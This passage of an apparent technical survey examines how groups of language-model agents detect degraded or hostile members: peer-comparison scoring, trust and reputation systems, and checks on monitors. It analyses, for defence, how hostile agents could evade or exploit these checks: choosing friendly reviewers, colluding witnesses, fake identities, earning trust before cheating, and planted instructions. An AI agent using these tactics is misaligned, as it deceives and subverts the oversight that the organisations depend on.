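It then averages the agent's last eight shortfalls. Healthy agents should average about zero, but with some models their averages vary more than with others. MeshHeal therefore makes a second comparison:

z = (x − m) / max(m − p, 0.10)

Here x is the agent's average shortfall, and m and p are the median and 25th percentile of its healthy peers' average shortfalls on that type of task. The formula measures the spread below the median because degraded peers that nobody has caught yet would inflate the spread above it.

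Suppose agent 57 has an average shortfall of 0.30, and its peers have a median of 0.02 and a 25th percentile of −0.05. The peers' spread is 0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.07, which is below the floor of 0.10, so MeshHeal uses 0.10:

z = (0.30 − 0.02) / 0.10 = 2.8

Without the floor, z would be 4. The floor prevents tiny differences from looking serious when the peers happen to score almost identically.

The controller changes an agent's state only when it has at least three comparable scores.

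| State | What the agent may do | Review | When the state changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Ordinary work | One reviewer, two if needed | Watched at z ≥ 1.2, isolated after two updates in a row with z ≥ 2 |
| Watched | Ordinary work | Always two reviewers | Normal at z < 1.2, isolated after two updates in a row with z ≥ 2 |
| Isolated | Only passing on messages and occasional trial tasks | Always two reviewers | Watched after one update with z < 2 |

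With z = 2.8, agent 57 becomes watched. If z is still 2 or more at the next update, MeshHeal isolates the agent, and its neighbours send customs forms elsewhere. After ten more tasks in the group, agent 57 becomes eligible for a trial task, called a recovery probe. It receives the probe when suitable work next reaches a neighbour. Without these probes, an isolated agent would produce no new work and could never show that it had recovered.

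A severe decline in quality quickly leads to isolation. In the tests, reviewers gave healthy agents' outputs an average score of 0.89 and degraded agents' outputs 0.08, so each bad output fell short by 0.81. If an agent had previously matched its peers and the peers' scores varied little, one bad output would raise its average shortfall over eight scores to 0.10, two would raise it to 0.20 and three to 0.30. Its z would be above 2 after both the second and third bad outputs, so the agent would be isolated after the third.

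Two updates in a row are weaker evidence than they appear, because their averages share seven of the eight scores. The risk to healthy agents is greatest at the start, when an average may cover only three scores. In that case, a single output that falls short by 0.8 raises the average to 0.27, enough for the first of the two updates.

MeshHeal keeps separate scores for each type of task and skill but gives the agent one overall state. If an agent's customs tool breaks while it still handles invoices well, its bad customs forms can bar it from both jobs. One good invoice could then return it to the watched state, in which it is allowed to fill in customs forms again. A separate state for each kind of work would avoid both problems.

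### Tests on question-answering tasks

*MeshHeal* tests its method with real language models on three sets of questions: reasoning puzzles (BBH), mathematics (MATH) and academic subjects (MMLU-Pro). The group had six agents, and each task required two skills. Three agents had each skill, and none had both. After 252 tasks, the researchers replaced gpt-oss-120b, the model behind two of the agents, with the much weaker Llama 3.2 1B, and ran 252 more tasks with different questions. The two agents' controllers and connections kept working normally.

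The researchers swapped models because instructions alone did little to limit what agents could do. Telling five models that they were unreliable at certain skills widened the performance gap between those skills and the others by only 1.5 to 5.8 percentage points. An agent that received a task by mistake could therefore often solve it anyway, which would have hidden routing errors.

| Method | Accuracy before the decline | Accuracy after it | Tokens per task after it |
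| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeshHeal | 0.831 | 0.839 | 51,000 |
| Symphony, which runs three plans and votes | 0.827 | 0.807 | 115,000 |
| Self-Anchored Consensus, in which teams filter and refine answers | 0.822 | 0.746 | 178,000 |
| RAPS, which uses reputation | 0.800 | 0.653 | 48,000 |
| AgentNet, which learns routes from past tasks | 0.729 | 0.557 | 43,000 |
| AutoGen, with a central manager | 0.787 | 0.424 | 15,000 |

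MeshHeal was more accurate than Symphony, the best alternative, and used fewer tokens. Most of its lead in accuracy came from MMLU-Pro, where it scored 0.814 against 0.742. On the other two sets, the difference was only about one percentage point. The reduction in token use is the clearer result. Reviews still used many tokens, and MeshHeal also used 51,000 tokens per task before the decline, when every agent was healthy.

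AutoGen's result is weak evidence about central managers in general, because one of the two degraded agents was its manager, which handled every task. A fairer test would also have degraded an ordinary worker while leaving the manager healthy.

A second experiment let the agents recover. Over 630 mathematics tasks, one agent's performance declined, then the other's, and later each had its original model restored. MeshHeal isolated the first agent after an average of 8.0 tasks and the second after 12.4. These figures count tasks across the whole group, so each agent had produced fewer bad outputs than its figure suggests. In all five runs, both agents stayed isolated until their original model was restored.

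These agents returned to normal work about 45 tasks after that. Their return took longer than their isolation because an agent gets at most one trial every ten tasks, and its old low scores remain in the average. Across all tasks after the first decline, MeshHeal was only slightly more accurate than Symphony, at 0.812 against 0.806, but it used less than half as many tokens.

Correcting outputs immediately also helped. On the BBH puzzles, MeshHeal answered 90.0% of questions correctly after the decline, but only 84.4% when the researchers switched off corrections. In a separate check of 32 wrong final answers, reviewers corrected 15, changed 3 to other wrong answers and left 14 unchanged. They made only one of 32 correct answers wrong.

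The researchers also copied the six-agent pattern to build groups of 96, 288 and 576 agents. A third of the agents in each group had declined, and MeshHeal isolated all of them, even when the 576-agent group had less than 1% of the possible connections. But the researchers had arranged the connections so that every agent doing ordinary work had a healthy neighbour with the same skill. They also gave larger groups more tasks, so each agent produced about as much evidence as in the small group. The result shows that local comparison can work in large groups under these conditions. In a real group, an agent with a rare skill may have no neighbour with the same skill to compare it with, and MeshHeal then never changes that agent's state.

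### Why compare with peers at all

A simpler detector would isolate any agent whose average score falls below a fixed limit. Another standard method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far scores fall below an expected level and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. It can detect a small, lasting decline, but someone has to set the expected level in advance.

The researchers tested both methods and comparison with peers on two pairs of models. Each test had two degraded and four healthy agents.

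| Detector | Pair A, degraded agents missed | Pair A, healthy agents isolated | Pair B, degraded agents missed | Pair B, healthy agents isolated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed limit | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| CUSUM | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Comparison with peers | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

In pair A, Gemma 3 4B replaced gpt-oss-120b, and in pair B, Llama 3.2 1B replaced Llama 3.3 70B. The fixed limit worked for pair B but isolated every healthy agent in pair A. Comparing agents with their peers worked for both pairs without adjustment, which matters if the three organisations use different models and change them often. Still, eight healthy agents are far too few to estimate how often this method isolates a healthy agent by mistake. If it did so for one in ten, a test with eight would show no errors 43% of the time.

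The declines in these tests were also very large. Because of the floor of 0.10, MeshHeal watches an agent only when its average shortfall is at least 0.12 above its peers' median, and isolates it only when the gap is at least 0.20. If the 3% drop that Anthropic measured lowered review scores by about 0.03, MeshHeal would not react. That may be acceptable for one agent, since removing it could do more harm than its slightly worse work.

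Isolating agents also increases the load on the rest. Huang and colleagues describe how overloaded storage servers at Azure kept crashing and restarting until the system removed them. Their work then overloaded other servers, which failed in the same way. If the manufacturer has three customs agents and MeshHeal isolates two, the third must handle three times as many forms and may reach its provider's rate limit. MeshHeal's rules don't limit how many agents it can isolate, so a group should set a minimum number that must stay in service, with closer review if necessary.

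### Dishonest reviewers and false skills

*MeshHeal* covers only gray failures and leaves other kinds of failure for future work. Its safeguards are weak against the agent 57 described in the previous section, where planted instructions turn it against the group.

A hostile reviewer can approve an accomplice's bad form by scoring it 1.0 three times. The scores are high and identical, so no second reviewer sees the form. Asking the same reviewer three times reduces random variation but doesn't protect against lying.

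A hostile reviewer can also damage a healthy agent's record. Suppose an honest reviewer gives a form 0.9 and a hostile one gives it 0. The average of 0.45 is just high enough for the group to accept the form, but it is 0.44 below the peers' average of 0.89, and that shortfall goes on the agent's record. If this happens in four of the agent's last eight reviews, its average shortfall is 0.22, which is enough to isolate it if its peers' median shortfall is zero and their shortfalls vary little.

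The greatest weakness is that each agent's own controller picks its reviewers, keeps its scores and announces when it should be isolated. This was safe in the tests because only the models had changed. An attacker who controls the whole agent could choose friendly reviewers and never announce that the agent should be isolated. The group could instead assign reviewers by hash, as Fireflies assigns observers, and have the reviewers sign their scores and send them to other peers.

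MeshHeal also assumes that each agent has the skills it declares. The tests guaranteed this was true by giving agents a strong model for their declared skills. In an open group, an agent that claims a skill it lacks would receive work and score low on it, and MeshHeal would probably isolate it after a while. Until then, it would also review other agents' work. The instructions tell a reviewer to give 0.5 if it can't judge the work, but that is above the limit of 0.40, so the group would accept the work unchecked. A reviewer that can't judge the work should pass it to another reviewer.

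### When all peers get worse together

Comparison with peers can't detect a decline that all of them share. Suppose three customs agents use the same provider, and a faulty update lowers all their scores from 0.89 to 0.59. At first, each agent's new scores are 0.30 below its peers' older average. But its peers have the same shortfall, and the formula for z subtracts their median shortfall, so z stays near zero. Once the peers' averages have also fallen to 0.59, the shortfall disappears. All three agents remain in the normal state while they make many more mistakes.

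*MeshHeal* acknowledges that its comparison works only while the peers' scores still reflect healthy work. The default that Anthropic changed in March 2026 would have affected every agent that used it. Comparison with peers would have had a better chance of finding the 2025 routing bug, which affected only some requests at a time.

Reviewers that use the same model may hide the problem even more, because they may no longer recognise the mistakes. The reviewing model's ability matters too. When Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the code containing the bug, the newer one found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but the older one did not.

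To detect a shared decline, the group needs a standard that doesn't come from its current members. It could mix old customs forms with known correct answers into each agent's work. If 20 agents each fill in 20 of these forms and normally get 5% wrong, the group should expect about 20 errors in 400 forms. If the error rate rises to 8%, it should expect about 32, which would rarely happen by chance at the normal rate. A single agent's expected errors would rise only from 1 to 1.6, too little to notice. The fixed limit can therefore work well as an alarm for the whole group, even though it worked badly for judging individual agents.

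The known forms have to go through the same software as real work, under similar conditions. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so an agent that started each test in a new session would have passed.

### Immune-inspired detection

Darabi, Naik and colleagues, in *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*, presented at the AAAI-26 conference, propose a detector modelled on immune cells. Each agent judges its peers during ordinary interactions, without asking other agents to review every output:

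1. A trained program turns each interaction into three numbers, which measure signs of normal work, signs of something unusual (such as nonsensical text) and signs of a known attack.
2. The agent adds up these numbers until their total reaches a threshold.
3. It then calculates a danger score, which is the weighted bad signs minus the weighted good signs, divided by the sum of both. The score ranges from −1 for safe to 1 for dangerous.
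4. The score raises or lowers the agent's trust in that peer, and agents spread their trust values by gossip.

With equal weights, a peer with 6 points of normal signs and 2 of unusual ones scores (2 − 6) / 8 = −0.5, so it looks fairly safe.

Darabi and colleagues tested their system with ten language models on programming, mathematics, translation, judging text quality and a cooperative cooking game. They either altered 20% of an agent's messages or replaced an agent with a misleading or careless one. With GPT-4o and a single malicious agent, the system identified that agent in 94% of runs, and the agent steered the group's decisions in 1.5%. Without gossip, these figures were 73% and 15.2%, and without any record of trust, they were 18% and 65.4%.

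These results are strong, but the paper leaves doubts about them. It reports the same 4.8% drop in performance and the same 93.4% recovery rate for altered messages as for a replaced agent, although these are different faults. Two of the four methods it compares against, MADDPG and MAPPO, are training methods for cooperating agents, and the paper says they assume reliable behaviour. The system isn't fully decentralised, because a central server combines what the agents learn about recognising danger signs.

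The system is also likely to react slowly when a good agent declines, because old evidence never loses weight. Suppose each safe assessment adds 0.9 to a peer's good record and 0.1 to its bad one, each dangerous assessment does the reverse, and both records start at 1. After 100 safe assessments, it would take 100 dangerous ones to bring trust down to 0.5. MeshHeal considers only the last eight scores, so a long good record protects an agent much less. Darabi and colleagues plan to make old evidence fade and to study attackers that work together.

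Both systems ran real language models on benchmark tasks, with faults that the researchers introduced. Researchers can check benchmark answers at once, but the manufacturer may learn that a customs form was wrong only when an official rejects it weeks later. Until then, the other agents have only the reviewers' scores as evidence.

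## Reputation from direct experience and from other agents' reports

Agent 12 must decide whether to give agent 57 another customs form. It can rely on its own dealings with agent 57 or ask witnesses, which are peers that report their own experience with agent 57. Its own experience is hard to fake but builds up slowly. If every agent hands ten forms a day to randomly chosen peers, agent 12 deals with agent 57 about once every 20 days. The other agents together deal with it far more often, but some of them may lie.

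### Two counts and an estimate

A reputation is an estimate of a peer's future conduct from records of its past conduct. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, compute it from two counts. Their model assumes that each encounter with agent 57 goes wrong with the same unknown probability. Agent 12 counts its bad and good encounters, adds 1 to each count and writes the result as Beta(x, y), where x stands for the bad ones. This is a probability distribution that shows how plausible each value of the unknown probability is, with

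mean = x / (x + y)

variance = xy / ((x + y)² × (x + y + 1))

The mean estimates the chance that the next encounter goes wrong, so a low mean is good. Jøsang and Ismail put good outcomes first instead of bad ones, so in their version a high mean is good.

Before any encounter, the record is Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 0.5. Three good encounters give Beta(1, 4), with a mean of 0.2. Four bad and 19 good encounters give Beta(5, 20), which also has a mean of 0.2 but a standard deviation of 0.08 instead of 0.16. Agent 12 should be more confident in the opinion based on 23 encounters. A form that is half right can add 0.5 to each count.

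Agents change, so old evidence should count for less. Before adding a new result, agent 12 can multiply both counts by a factor λ. With λ = 0.9, the two counts never add up to more than 1 / (1 − λ) = 10, so they reflect roughly the last ten encounters. *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2004) suggests choosing λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of encounters over which a peer's behaviour probably stays the same.

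Suppose agent 57 has delivered 100 good forms and then delivers only bad ones, and agent 12 stops using it when the mean reaches 0.7. Agent 12 then stops after 235 bad forms without discounting, but after only 12 with λ = 0.9. With discounting, however, agent 12 never becomes very certain. At an error rate of 10%, the standard deviation stays near 0.09, so agent 12 can hardly tell an agent that gets 5% of its forms wrong from one that gets 15% wrong.

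### How RAPS combines experience and reports

RAPS, which Li and colleagues proposed in February 2026, applies this model to language-model agents. Agents declare what kind of work they do, and each agent's own matching program decides which peers receive its results. The reputation part works as follows:

1. Agent 12 passes work to agent 57 and receives the result. Agent 12's local checker, usually a language model, marks the result 0 if it is useful and 1 if it finds misbehaviour, such as a factual error or misuse of a tool.
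2. Agent 12 multiplies both of its counts for agent 57 by 0.9 and adds 1 to the first count for misbehaviour or to the second for good work.
3. It may ask a few witnesses that recently dealt with agent 57. Each sends the two counts from its own direct experience.
4. Agent 12 runs a deviation test, which compares each report with its current opinion and rejects it if the two differ too much.
5. It keeps a separate pair of counts for each witness, which records how often that witness's reports fail the test.
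6. It multiplies the counts in each accepted report by a small weight ω and adds them to its overall opinion of agent 57.
7. It keeps sending work to agent 57 as long as the mean of that opinion is below 0.7.

The method follows Buchegger and Le Boudec, who designed it for radio networks in which devices forward each other's messages. Witnesses share only direct experience, so honest agents don't repeat rumours about agent 57. The separate counts for witnesses matter because an agent that does its own work well can still lie about others. Jøsang and Ismail give more weight to reports from agents with a good reputation, which would let an agent with flawless customs forms slander others effectively.

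One rule in RAPS appears to be reversed by mistake. Li and colleagues also accept a report that fails the deviation test if the mean of the witness's own counts is at or above a threshold. But the first of those counts records failed tests, so a high mean indicates an unreliable witness. Buchegger and Le Boudec use the same counts but trust witnesses whose mean is below the threshold.

Exclusion may also be permanent. Once agent 12 stops sending work to agent 57, it collects no evidence that could change its rating of agent 57. Buchegger and Le Boudec shrink both counts during quiet periods so that an agent can regain trust, but shrinking both by the same factor doesn't change the mean. An excluded agent needs trial tasks, like those in MeshHeal.

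### What the deviation test blocks

RAPS measures the deviation as

deviation = |mean of the report − mean of agent 12's opinion| / √(variance of the report + variance of the opinion)

and rejects a report if the result reaches a tolerance δ. Li and colleagues don't give their value of δ, so take 2.

Ignoring discounting, suppose agent 12 has had three good encounters with agent 57. Its opinion of agent 57 is Beta(1, 4), with a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.027. One of the insurer's agents reports eight bad encounters and two good ones, or Beta(9, 3), which has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.014. The deviation is 0.55 / √0.041, or about 2.7, so agent 12 rejects the report.

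If the insurer's agent is lying, the test has blocked a false report. But agent 57 may work carefully for the carrier and carelessly for the insurer. In that case, the report is true, yet agent 12 still rejects it and counts it against the honest witness. Buchegger and Le Boudec anticipated part of this problem, since the first report of a peer's misbehavior always contradicts what everyone else believes. They therefore reduce the influence of witnesses that deviate but don't punish them in any other way.

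Rejecting a true warning about agent 57 does little harm while agent 12 is only choosing who fills in its own forms, because agent 57 treats the carrier well. It does more harm if agent 12 has to vote on expelling agent 57, or if agent 57 later treats the carrier as badly as it treats the insurer.

How well the test protects against slander depends on how much agent 12 already knows.

| Agent 12's good encounters with agent 57 | Its opinion | Deviation of the report Beta(9, 3) | Result at a tolerance of 2 |
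| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.8 | Accepted |
| 1 | Beta(1, 2) | 1.6 | Accepted |
| 2 | Beta(1, 3) | 2.2 | Rejected |
| 3 | Beta(1, 4) | 2.7 | Rejected |

Before it has any experience, agent 12 accepts every report, because the deviation from Beta(1, 1) can't exceed 1.73. A liar that reports first can therefore shape agent 12's opinion, and later honest reports may then fail the test. The liar can also claim a huge number of observations. If ω is 0.1, a report of Beta(1001, 1) adds 100 to the count of misbehaviour. With λ = 0.9, an honest record can't total more than 10, so agent 12 should reject or scale down any report that does.

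### Counting the same evidence twice

In RAPS, agent 12 can ask witnesses about agent 57 each time it receives a result from agent 57, and it adds their whole records with every request. If a witness hasn't dealt with agent 57 since the last request, agent 12 counts the same encounters again. Jøsang and Ismail state that each record may be counted only once when records are combined, because the mathematics assumes independent evidence.

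Each of agent 12's own encounters adds 1 to its counts. A witness with a full record of 10 adds 10ω per request, which is also 1 if ω is 0.1, the weight Buchegger and Le Boudec used in their simulation. One request to that witness would then count as much as one of agent 12's own encounters, even though reports were supposed to be weak evidence.

Colluding witnesses can exploit this with small lies. They first report that agent 57 is slightly unreliable, which passes the test and shifts agent 12's opinion a little, so the next report can be slightly worse. Suppose agent 57 always works well, agent 12 asks the same four colluders after every encounter, each claims a record of 10, and the tolerance is 2. The four supply 80% of the evidence, and agent 12's estimate eventually rises to about 0.74, above the limit of 0.7, so agent 12 stops using agent 57. With three colluders, the estimate stops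 at about 0.67, and agent 12 keeps using agent 57.

In *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, Mundinger and Le Boudec (2006) found a similar jump in a mathematical model of a system with a deviation test. Liars had no effect until their number passed a threshold.

Agent 12 can easily avoid the double counting by keeping only the latest report from each witness and recalculating its opinion from those reports and its own record. It can also cap the combined weight of all reports at, say, half the weight of its own experience, but it would then learn more slowly about peers it rarely meets.

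### RAPS against hostile agents

Li and colleagues tested RAPS on 153 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of questions on academic subjects. They made agents hostile by replacing their role descriptions with instructions to lie. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Truthful and hostile agents | RAPS | RAPS without reputation | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
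| 5 and 0 | 88.2 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| 4 and 1 | 87.6 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| 3 and 2 | 84.3 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 83.0 | 33.3 | 32.0 |
| 5 and 5 | 86.3 | 53.6 | 52.9 |

With two truthful and three hostile agents, reputation raised RAPS's score from 33.3% to 83.0%, far too large a difference to be chance. The hostile majority couldn't outvote the truthful agents because RAPS doesn't use voting. Each agent judges its peers with its own checker, and a single agent writes the final answer. Li and colleagues don't say whether a hostile agent could be the one that writes it.

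The checkers also had an easy task. They ran on the same commercial model as the agents, which answered 81.7% of these questions correctly by itself, so they could usually spot a deliberately wrong answer. A single agent reasoning step by step scored 83.0%, the same as the group with three liars.

It is less clear how much the reputations themselves contributed. The published algorithm resets all counts to 1 at the start of each question. One bad mark then gives a mean of 1.9 / 2.8 = 0.68, just below the limit for exclusion, so an agent excludes a liar only after giving it two bad marks. Each question allowed at most five rounds. The checkers' judgments of single answers probably contributed much of the effect. In Li and colleagues' example, only the answer that passed the check goes on to the agent that inspects the results.

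The hostile agents in the test gave wrong answers, but Li and colleagues don't report that any of them sent false reports about peers, and the published algorithm has no step for witness reports. The deviation test, the trust in witnesses and the merging of reports therefore remain unproven for language-model agents. In MeshHeal's tests, RAPS also lost accuracy when two of the agents ran on a weak model.

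### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted peers

In RAPS, every agent has its own opinion of agent 57. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* instead describes a way to compute one value for each member that the whole group shares. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust in 2003 for file-sharing networks, where anonymous members spread fake files.

Each agent i subtracts its bad encounters with peer j from its good ones and replaces negative results with zero. It then divides by the total over all peers, so that its ratings c_ij add up to 1. The trust t_j in agent j depends on how much trust its raters have themselves:

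t_j = (1 − a) × Σ c_ij t_i + a × p_j

The sum runs over all agents i. The values p_j also add up to 1 and are nonzero only for a few pre-trusted peers. The share of trust that always goes to those peers is a. The agents start from any values and apply the formula repeatedly until the results settle.

An example with four agents shows why the pre-trusted peers are necessary. Agent 1 gives all its trust to agent 2. Agent 2 gives 95% to agent 1 and, by mistake, 5% to agent 3. Agents 3 and 4 collude and give all their trust to each other. Only agent 1 is pre-trusted.

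| Share a for pre-trusted peers | Final trust in the two colluders together |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 2% |

Trust that reaches the colluders never flows back, so without a pre-trusted peer they end up with all of it. Increasing *a* limits the damage but gives the pre-trusted peers more power. Buchegger and Le Boudec object that members have to trust these peers however the peers behave. In the example, each organisation could name one pre-trusted monitor, but the three organisations would have to agree on the shares and would need a way to replace a monitor that an attacker takes over.

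Buchegger and Le Boudec also note that a bad reputation can be a reward. EigenTrust sends fewer requests to members with low trust, so a member that misbehaves to avoid work gets less of it. An agent whose operator pays for every model call would benefit in the same way.

### False names and fresh names

A Sybil attacker controls many identities and can make them praise each other. According to Traupman's summary of a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman, every system whose reputations stay the same when someone merely relabels the members is open to such an attack. Suppose the attacker creates one fake for each of the 200 agents and makes the fakes rate each other exactly as the real agents do. The two groups then have identical ratings, so one of the fakes has the same reputation as the best-rated honest agent.

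The solution to fake agents is to treat members differently from the start. EigenTrust does this with its pre-trusted peers. Another method calculates trust from the position of the agent that is asking. Agent 12's trust in agent 57 is the largest amount that can flow from agent 12 to agent 57 along chains of ratings, where each rating limits how much can pass. If agent 12 gives agents 20 and 30 ratings of 5 and 4, and they give agent 57 ratings of 2 and 1, at most 3 can reach agent 57. Agent 57 can create a thousand fakes that praise it, but trust from agent 12 can reach them only through agent 57, so agent 57's total stays at 3.

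Each fake can still receive up to 3 as well. Agent 57 could do bad work under one fake name, then drop that name and continue under the next. Whether fakes are worthwhile therefore also depends on what members can obtain with their reputation. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) study fakes that report invented work for each other and propose minimum requirements for resisting the most profitable attacks of this kind.

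A cheat can also start again under a new name, which Jøsang and Ismail point out erases all feedback. Friedman and Resnick, in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), analysed what happens when new names are free. If members welcomed strangers, cheats would keep returning under new names. Members therefore have to treat every newcomer with suspicion until it has proved itself, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

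Under the rules of RAPS, a newcomer's score for misbehavior starts at 0.5, and an agent excludes the newcomer after two bad results push the score above the limit of 0.7. If the 199 peers don't exchange reports, an agent can fill in 398 bad forms under each new name before they have all excluded it. The group could instead start newcomers at Beta(9, 1), with a mean of 0.9. Each peer would then demand three good trial forms, so an honest newcomer would have to fill in 597 before everybody accepted it.

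Friedman and Resnick propose, as remedies, an entry fee or a name that each person can obtain only once. The 200 agents have a better option because each credential names an organisation. A new agent from the manufacturer can start with the average record of the manufacturer's earlier newcomers, which gives the manufacturer a reason not to send cheats.

### Agents that pass on judgments in words

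Counts don't record why an agent received a bad mark. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents describe each other's conduct in their own words. They use their system, ALIGN, to test whether this gossip makes agents help peers that can't repay them.

In the main game, agents meet in random pairs. One agent, the donor, may pay a cost c to give the other, the recipient, a larger benefit b. Roles switch in the next round, and no pair meets twice. After each meeting, the recipient broadcasts a message about the donor in one of five tones, from positive to negative. Donors read the whole log of messages before deciding whether to give. All agents are instructed to pursue their own interest.

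If everyone refuses to help agents with a bad name, a donor that pays c now can expect b in the next round. Helping is worthwhile if

γ × b ≥ c

where γ is how much the agent values the next round compared with this one. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, γ must be at least 0.25. This works only if the game has no known end. In a known last round, a selfish agent has no reason to help, which removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the start. An agent whose operator plans to shut it down on Friday is in the same position. Zhu and colleagues also show that universal refusal remains stable even with gossip, so only experiments can show what real agents do.

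Zhu and colleagues ran these experiments with eight language models. Without gossip, a selfish donor gains nothing by helping. DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and LLaMA 4 Maverick never helped in that condition, but GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time. Zhu and colleagues report that gossip consistently increased cooperation, and that agents gradually shut out peers that kept refusing to help. They also report that the system withstood colluding and untruthful gossipers because agents compared messages with their own experience. Simple good-or-bad labels could not fully replace the written messages. Reasoning models followed the incentives more closely than chat models, which often helped even when they gained nothing by it.

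Honest gossip is more useful in this setting than it would be among the 200 agents. Every message reaches everyone here, but hostile peers in a real group can withhold messages. A recipient also knows for certain whether the donor donated, while the recipient of a customs form may not know whether it is correct. The agents' models also read free text from strangers, which exposes them to planted instructions.

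### Checking the current answer as well as the record

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, start from the objection that a good record doesn't stop an agent from lying now. Their system, from September 2026, combines the answers of several agents to the same question. In their example, three hostile agents with high reputations give a wrong answer to a mathematics problem and seven honest agents give the right one. A vote weighted only by past performance can choose the wrong answer. MiniRep works in four steps:

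1. It scores each answer by its agreement with the others and by the judgment of a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Agents that run on the same model don't count as independent support.
2. A second small network looks for signs of manipulation, such as attempts to override instructions.
3. The system adjusts each agent's weight from past tasks by these results, limits the total weight of agents that share a model, and selects seven of the ten agents.
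4. It combines their answers, and only then updates the records.

Zhang and colleagues made three of ten agents hostile and tested seven attacks, based partly on the categories in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru. In some attacks, the hostile agents agreed on one wrong answer. In others, they behaved well at first to build a reputation, or changed a single arithmetic step. The seven attacks, four mixtures of strong and weak models, and four choices of which agents were hostile gave 112 attack conditions for each set of tasks. They compared their method with seven others, including equal voting, EigenTrust and the Beta model.

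| Task and measure | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (MATH), accuracy | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Programming (HumanEval Pro), programs that pass the tests | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| Emotions in text (GoEmotions), exact matches | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| Emotions in text, partial credit (F1) | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |

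Only the mathematics result is a clear gain. MiniRep led by 7.5 percentage points without an attack and by 7.6 under attack, so most of its advantage comes from choosing better answers rather than from resisting hostile agents. The other methods lacked MiniRep's small verifying model, which makes it hard to tell how much the reputation records added.

Each set had only 100 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error. They reused stored answers, so the agents never debated and hostile ones had no chance to persuade the rest. MiniRep also depends on a central program that sees all the answers and needs to be told which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues expect an agent registry to supply that information.

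### Honest in small matters, dishonest in a large one

Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and by making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

An agent can build a good record on small tasks and then cheat on a large one. If agent 57 correctly fills in 50 forms worth €5 each, its record is Beta(1, 51), with an estimated risk of 2%. If it then requests a payment of €10,000, that estimate is almost useless, because it comes from cases in which cheating would have gained at most €5.

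Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting feedback by the value of the transaction. Agent 57's record would then show €250 of honest business, and peers could refuse any request that is large by comparison. But accomplices can report large transactions with each other that never happened, so agent 12 should count only its own dealings and those of witnesses it trusts.

Even an accurate record may not deter a theft worth more than the agent's future earnings. If agent 57 earns its operator €300 a month and would otherwise stay for a year, expulsion costs the operator €3,600, so stealing €10,000 is profitable even if everybody finds out at once. For payments larger than those earnings, peers need a deposit or signatures from a quorum.

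Zhang and colleagues tested agents that behaved well until they had a good reputation and then attacked. On 100 programming tasks, with seven strong and three weak models, MiniRep beat the best other method in five of eight conditions by one to three points, where one point is one program. It tied in two conditions and lost one by three points.

Witnesses can also build trust by reporting truthfully for a long time before they lie. They can do this without experience of their own by repeating what others report. Buchegger and Le Boudec answer that discounting makes old honesty count for less. The truthful reports also strengthen the opinions that a later lie would have to overturn.

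### After a change of model

All these estimates assume that the agent will keep behaving as before, but a new model, a new prompt or a planted instruction can change its behavior suddenly. Suppose agent 57 has delivered 100 good forms and its provider then installs a model that gets half its forms wrong. After five more forms, the estimated error rate is about 3% without discounting and about 20% with λ = 0.9, both far below the true 50%. Ordinary discounting suits gradual change better than sudden change because it reduces the weight of old evidence at the same rate whether or not the agent has changed.

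If the credential lists the model's version, peers can react when it changes. Agent 12 could keep only a tenth of its good evidence, which turns Beta(1, 101) into Beta(1, 11). After five forms, half of them wrong on average, the estimated error rate would be about 21%, even though the original record was ten times as long as the one discounting retains. Agent 12 should keep all the bad evidence, because otherwise an agent with a poor record could clear it by announcing a new version.

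## Failed monitors and failures that happen together

When a worker stops, whoever is waiting for its customs form notices that it hasn't come. A failed monitor can go unnoticed because nobody is waiting for an alarm. If monitor 7 stops working, its nine agents carry on and the group receives no alarms, just as it would if all nine were behaving well.

Pings and progress signals can detect a monitor that crashes or hangs, but not one that keeps reading forms and approves them all, perhaps because a software update cuts off every document after the first page.

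It helps if monitors report what they have checked as well as what they have found. Suppose monitor 7 oversees nine agents that each fill in ten forms a day and get 5% wrong. If it normally catches 90% of the bad forms, it should find about four a day, and it would find none on fewer than 2% of days. Its peers therefore have reason to investigate if it reports checking all 90 forms and finding nothing, even for one day. This comparison doesn't work for rare offences. If an agent tries to steal money once a year, a monitor that can't recognise theft has the same record as a good one for most of that year.

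### Checking the monitors

Monitors can check one another's work. For example, monitor 15 could re-read nine of the 90 forms that monitor 7 handles each day. If monitor 7 approves everything, monitor 15 finds the first bad form after about two and a half days on average. One such form is weak evidence that monitor 7 has failed, because a healthy monitor also approves a bad form occasionally, and monitor 15 would find one about every 24 days.

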